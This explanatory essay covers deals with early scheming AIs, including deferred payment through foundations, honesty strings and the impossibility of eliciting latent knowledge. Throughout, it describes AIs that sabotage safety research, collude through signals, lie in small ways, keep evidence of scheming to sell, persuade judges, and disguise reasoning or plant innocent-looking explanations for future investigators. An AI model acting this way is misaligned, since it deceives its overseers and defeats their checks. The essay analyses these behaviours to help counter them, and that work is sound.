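A schemer is an AI that appears to cooperate while secretly working towards its own goals. The proposal targets early schemers, which have little chance (about 1% at most) of gaining significant control over the future and should expect more capable AIs to replace them. Such an AI might know that it has sabotaged safety research, or which signals its copies use to collude. Its developers have no known answers to check its claims about this against, and it has no reason to tell them what it knows unless they offer something in return.

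### From stored records to payment

The deal has five parts:

1. The company stores the AI's weights (the numbers it learned in training), important conversations and logs of what it did.
2. The company donates money to a foundation, earmarked for that AI. The trustees represent the AI's interests, but may not break the law or endanger humanity.
3. The AI agrees to cooperate and helps write documents about the deal. The company trains the AI on them so that its other copies know about the deal too.
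4. Years later, when society has adjusted to advanced AI, investigators examine the records. They use more capable AI models that they trust, and interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside a model. They look for sabotage, withheld ideas and attacks on the company.
5. If the AI kept its side of the deal, it can spend the money on anything harmless, such as computing time or a charity. It may get some of the money earlier, but most stays invested until the investigation.

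The foundation is there because an AI is not a legal person and can't enforce a contract. With a foundation, the AI mainly has to trust the trustees, who would also have to make sure the investigation happens. Law professor Peter Salib would go further and let AIs own property and sign contracts, as companies do.

In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Redwood Research analyst Lukas Finnveden recommends that companies save at least the AI's weights, and ideally the prompts. He considers other records less important because investigators could observe the old model's behavior by running it again in realistic situations. That would show how willing the AI generally was to help, which may be enough to set a fair payment, but it couldn't show whether the AI sabotaged a particular project.

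### What the AI stands to gain

*Making deals with early schemers* illustrates the possible gains with made-up chances of who ends up in control:

| | Humans | Early AI | Later AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI cooperates | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Early AI sabotages | 50% | 1% | 49% |

Suppose humans promise the early AI a share s of all future resources if they stay in control, and the AI believes with probability q that they will keep the promise. If it cares only about the size of its own share, cooperation is worth 0.9 × q × s to it, and sabotage is worth 0.01. When q is 0.5, a share of 2.2% makes cooperation the better choice. When q is 0.1, it takes 11%. Humans benefit as long as they give away less than 44%, so a deal can benefit both sides even if the AI is very doubtful.

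This assumes that investigators never pay a saboteur. If they instead can't recognise sabotage and always pay, sabotage is worth 0.01 + 0.5 × q × s. When q is 0.5, the AI still does better to cooperate for any share above 5%, because it gets paid only if humans stay in control. Stastny and colleagues give this as a reason to expect an AI to keep its word even when nobody can check for years.

A stake in the future does little to prevent small lies, however. If the AI misreports one finding, the chance that humans stay in control hardly changes, so the incentive to be honest has to come from the investigation. Let R be the payment, d the value today of a dollar paid later, and b what the lie is worth to the AI. Let h be the chance that investigators approve payment for an honest AI and g the chance that they approve it for a dishonest one. Honesty pays if

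q × d × R × (h − g) ≥ b

This is the spot-check formula again, except that the AI may also doubt the promise or dislike the wait. Suppose the lie is worth $1,000, q is 0.5, the AI doesn't mind waiting, and investigators approve payment for 95% of honest AIs and 15% of dishonest ones. The table shows the payment needed in this case, and how it rises when one thing changes:

| Change | Payment needed |
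|---|---|
| None | $2,500 |
| The AI gives the promise only a 10% chance | $12,500 |
| The AI waits ten years and values money 20% less for each year of delay | $23,300 |
| Investigators approve payment for 90% of dishonest AIs | $40,000 |

Offering more money can only partly make up for an AI's doubt that it will be paid, because an implausibly generous offer may itself look like a trick. It also works less well on an AI for which each extra dollar matters less than the one before. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to have this trait, so that they would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100. They would then prefer a likely, modest payment to a small chance of successful rebellion. But if such an AI doubted the promise, doubling the payment would make the offer less than twice as appealing.

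### Making the promise believable

An AI has good reasons to doubt what developers tell it, because they choose its training data, control what it sees, and routinely test it in invented situations. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, points out in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what people want.

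Finnveden suggests three policies for AI companies. First, they would not stage fake versions of the deals they may one day want to offer AIs. They could still stage fake opportunities to misbehave as a safety test, which Finnveden considers different enough from a deal. Second, they would choose a piece of text, the "honesty string", and never lie to a model when that text is present. They would filter the string out of what ordinary users type. Third, they would compensate AIs that lose out by helping people, especially if someone had deceived those AIs.

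The promise of compensation would cover any action that an AI reasonably believed would benefit humans to its own disadvantage, if someone eventually found out about it. The AI wouldn't have to negotiate first. A commenter on the 2025 proposal favoured a similar one-sided promise, because negotiating could force the AI to reveal its goals before it knows whether anyone will compensate it. Finnveden would base the compensation on both what the AI expected its action to achieve and what happened. An AI that honestly reported a likely security flaw could then be compensated even if the flaw turned out to be harmless.

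*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. The company would put statements it vouches for between special tags, log every authorised use of the tags, and publish a quarterly compliance report. It would keep the prompts from tests that deceived a model, and the weights of every deployed model unless the model asked it not to. It could put false statements between the tags when testing certain models, but only if it had trained those models not to trust the tags.

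The draft is much weaker on payment. The company would state that it intends to compensate AIs but "cannot make firm commitments at this stage", so it could follow every rule and never pay. Putting money into a foundation beforehand would help, but the AI would still have to believe that the foundation exists and that nobody will take the money back.

### Paying part of the reward early

Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed payment doesn't work for an AI that strongly prefers to have resources now. Another commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thought the post understated the benefits of early payment, which would appeal to impatient AIs and build trust in the whole scheme. This commenter would let an AI spend money early if people can confirm that the AI helped and that the spending is harmless. In the example above, if a few early payments raised the AI's confidence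 in the promise from 10% to 50%, the later payment could fall from $12,500 to $2,500.

Rewarding an AI early works well when people can check its help at once, such as when it demonstrates an ability it had been hiding. This is harder when the AI promises to stop sabotaging safety research, because today's AI judges do poorly at comparing research proposals. Rewards based on their verdicts would partly reward the AI for impressing the judges.

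Companies can start building a record of keeping promises now. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of misleading the experimenters. In one version, an objection could earn up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice. According to Transformer, Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But the money had no more effect than an offer to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment shows that a model may respond to an offer, but it is only weak evidence that payment makes a difference.

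Finnveden praises the researchers for keeping their promise, but notes that the original prompt also contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. He recommends telling the model in future that the specific promises are real but other information may be false. He criticises an earlier experiment on models trained to hide bad behaviour, in which researchers offered a model a similar deal but did nothing for it when it confessed.

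A deal can also create the behaviour it is meant to expose. As Transformer points out, an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming could encourage an AI to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Better investigators wouldn't prevent this, because the evidence would be genuine. The company would have to pay only for evidence of scheming that took place before the AI could have expected the offer.

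### A promised reward and a training reward

A promise can influence only an AI that has goals, understands the offer and expects the payment to serve those goals. Training doesn't need any of this, because an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, whether or not the model wants a high score or knows that it got one.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses an auction to explain how offering a reward for honesty differs from training an AI to be honest. If the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to them. This works on people whose preferences are already fixed, and only if the auctioneer hands over the object. Training, by contrast, is supposed to shape the AI's goals, so that people can later ask it a question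 and get an honest answer without rewarding it.

The two kinds of reward also differ in timing. A company can set money aside in 2027 and let a judge decide in 2035 who gets it, but a training score has to exist during training. By 2035, the 2027 model will probably have been out of use for years, and a verdict on its answers can't change how it behaved.

### Three ways to use a judge who doesn't exist yet

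Developers could train a second model to predict the future judge's verdicts, and use its predictions as training scores now. They would have to train this predictor on existing verdicts, perhaps from cases where a careful review later corrected a quick one. If the predictor has learned the errors of present judges, training will push the first model towards the answers those judges would reward, even if the future judge is unbiased. Training also gives the first model many chances to find answers that the predictor overrates, as happened with the weak grader in the rubric experiments.

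Another option is to store the model's answers until the stronger judge arrives, then have the judge grade them and train a successor on the grades. The old model couldn't tailor its answers to a judge that didn't exist yet. But the successor will learn any error that the judge makes consistently. If the judge rejects 5% of true claims and accepts 2% of false ones, a successor that gives a claim a 0.7 probability of being true does best to report 0.67. The judge may also know less than the successor. A judge built in 2030 may know everything that a 2027 model knows, but not everything that another 2030 model knows. If the judge later grades the successor's own answers, the successor can learn to persuade it.

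A company could also skip training and rely on the promise alone. The AI then has to guess how a future judge will err, which is hard if it knows nothing about the judge. If it has no reason to expect errors in one direction, its best report is its honest belief. But it may be able to predict what the judge will see. It could misbehave where nobody keeps logs, or write innocent-looking explanations for future investigators to find.

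| Method | What could make the AI honest | Judge errors that remain a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a predicted verdict | Changes to its weights now | Predictable and inducible errors of the predictor |
| Regrade old answers to train a successor | Changes to the successor's weights | Predictable errors of the future judge, and inducible ones once it grades new answers |
| Rely on the promise | Its own wish for the payment | Errors caused by missing or misleading records |

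Random errors matter least for all three. Relying on the promise avoids training the judge's mistakes into the model, but it does nothing if the AI doesn't believe the promise or doesn't care about the payment. Regrading has no effect on the model that gave the answers. That model might try to use its answers to influence its successor, and Stastny and colleagues list sabotaging the next model's training among the things a deal should prevent.

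### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable AI to report honestly what it believes, including about things that the people asking can't observe. Those things are called "latent" whether or not the AI can observe them directly.

Friedl and colleagues use the example of an AI weather reporter that receives a question about the weather and a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same measurements. If they ask for the temperature, they can score the answer 1 if it matches the measurement and 0 if it doesn't. If they ask whether the sun was shining, they can't score the answer this way because the station doesn't measure sunshine. The AI may still be able to work it out, since sunshine affects the temperature and the other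 measurements.

They call an AI robustly capable if it does as well as possible at its goal however circumstances change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. If the AI's score depends on the real wind, which the developers check at another station, a robustly capable AI that learns about the fault will stop repeating the gauge's reading. It will instead estimate the wind from the other measurements and what is normal for the area.

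An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the AI considers most likely. A football referee relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest mistake. Under deferred evaluation with a perfect judge, an infallible video review would check every call after the match, and the referee would get a bonus for each correct one. The referee would then do best by always making the call that seems most likely to be right, so the bonus would reward honesty.

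Developers can make mistakes when they judge an AI's answers. Suppose they judge answers about sunshine from the temperature alone, and so regularly count warm, cloudy days as sunny. An AI that can tell from the rainfall that a warm day was cloudy will still get a higher score for saying "sunny". Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that if the evaluator makes such mistakes in training, every robustly capable AI will be an "evaluation simulator", which says what the evaluator would accept.

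Their AI has to give one answer instead of a probability, so small errors by the evaluator often don't change which answer is rewarded. With the judge who rejects 20% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones, the honest answer and the rewarded answer differ only when the AI thinks the probability that the claim is true is between 0.50 and 0.57.

### Why perfect feedback is not enough

Better judges could remove the mistakes from training. Friedl and colleagues prove that this still doesn't guarantee an honest AI. They illustrate the problem with an AI that learns to say whether computer code is correct. A human engineer grades its answers and makes no mistakes on the code used in training. Later the AI has to assess code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice:

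| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest AI | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code in training | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Faulty code in training | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Code with a subtle fault, after training | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

In training, an AI that says what it believes and an AI that says what the engineer would accept give the same answers and get the same scores. A training method based only on those answers cannot distinguish between them. The theorem therefore applies to any method that does not favor one AI over another when both do equally well in training. Such a method may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would be wrong in even one situation outside training.

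The same thing could happen to the weather reporter. Suppose every warm day in training was sunny, so the developers' guesses from the temperature were always right. One AI has learned to report the most likely weather, and another has learned to report what the developers would infer from the temperature. Their reports will differ on the first warm, cloudy day after training, but the developers will still guess "sunny" and think the honest AI has made a mistake.

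The theorem doesn't give the probability of a dishonest result. Some training methods may happen to favour honest models, for example because honesty is easier to learn than a detailed model of the evaluator. But developers couldn't confirm this from the AI's answers during training. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same set of variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Their result about learnable mistakes assumes that the AI's answer doesn't affect the evaluator's verdict, so it leaves out persuasion, another way the AI could be rewarded for dishonesty.

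A stronger future judge would help by grading harder questions correctly. If the engineer's replacement can find subtle faults, developers can train a successor on code that contains them, and an AI that imitates the old engineer will get lower scores. An AI that imitates the new judge will still get perfect scores. It would be equivalent to an honest AI only if the judge were right in every situation that could arise.

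### What inspecting the model could change

The theorem doesn't rule out methods that use more than the AI's behaviour. If a future judge could read a model's beliefs from its internals, it could tell an honest AI from an evaluation simulator even if both had given identical answers. Friedl and colleagues hope researchers will try using interpretability tools to provide feedback in training.

Inspection could also distinguish between two AIs that both report 0.6 when only one believes it, so a foundation could pay only the honest one. The foundation could also pay an AI that was honest but wrong, which it can't reliably do with an ordinary score against a verdict. Investigators would need the prompts as well as the weights, since a model can form different beliefs from different information.

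If developers reward a model in training whenever the inspection tool classifies it as honest, the model may learn to get that classification without being honest. This brings back part of the original problem, because the tool becomes another evaluator whose mistakes the model can learn. Developers could avoid this by using the tool only to decide on payment. An old model's stored weights can't adapt to a tool invented ten years later, although a scheming model might have tried to disguise its reasoning in advance.

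Inspectors would also have to translate what they find into the terms of the question, but an advanced AI may represent the world in ways that don't correspond to human concepts. Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside and ask what an honest answer would mean if nothing in the AI's representation of the world matched the question.

Even a perfect reading would reveal only what the model believed. Inspectors might establish that a model reported a 0.7 chance that vaccination prevented more than 10 million deaths in its first year, and that this matched its belief. They could then conclude that it had been honest and release its payment, but they still wouldn't know how many deaths vaccination prevented.
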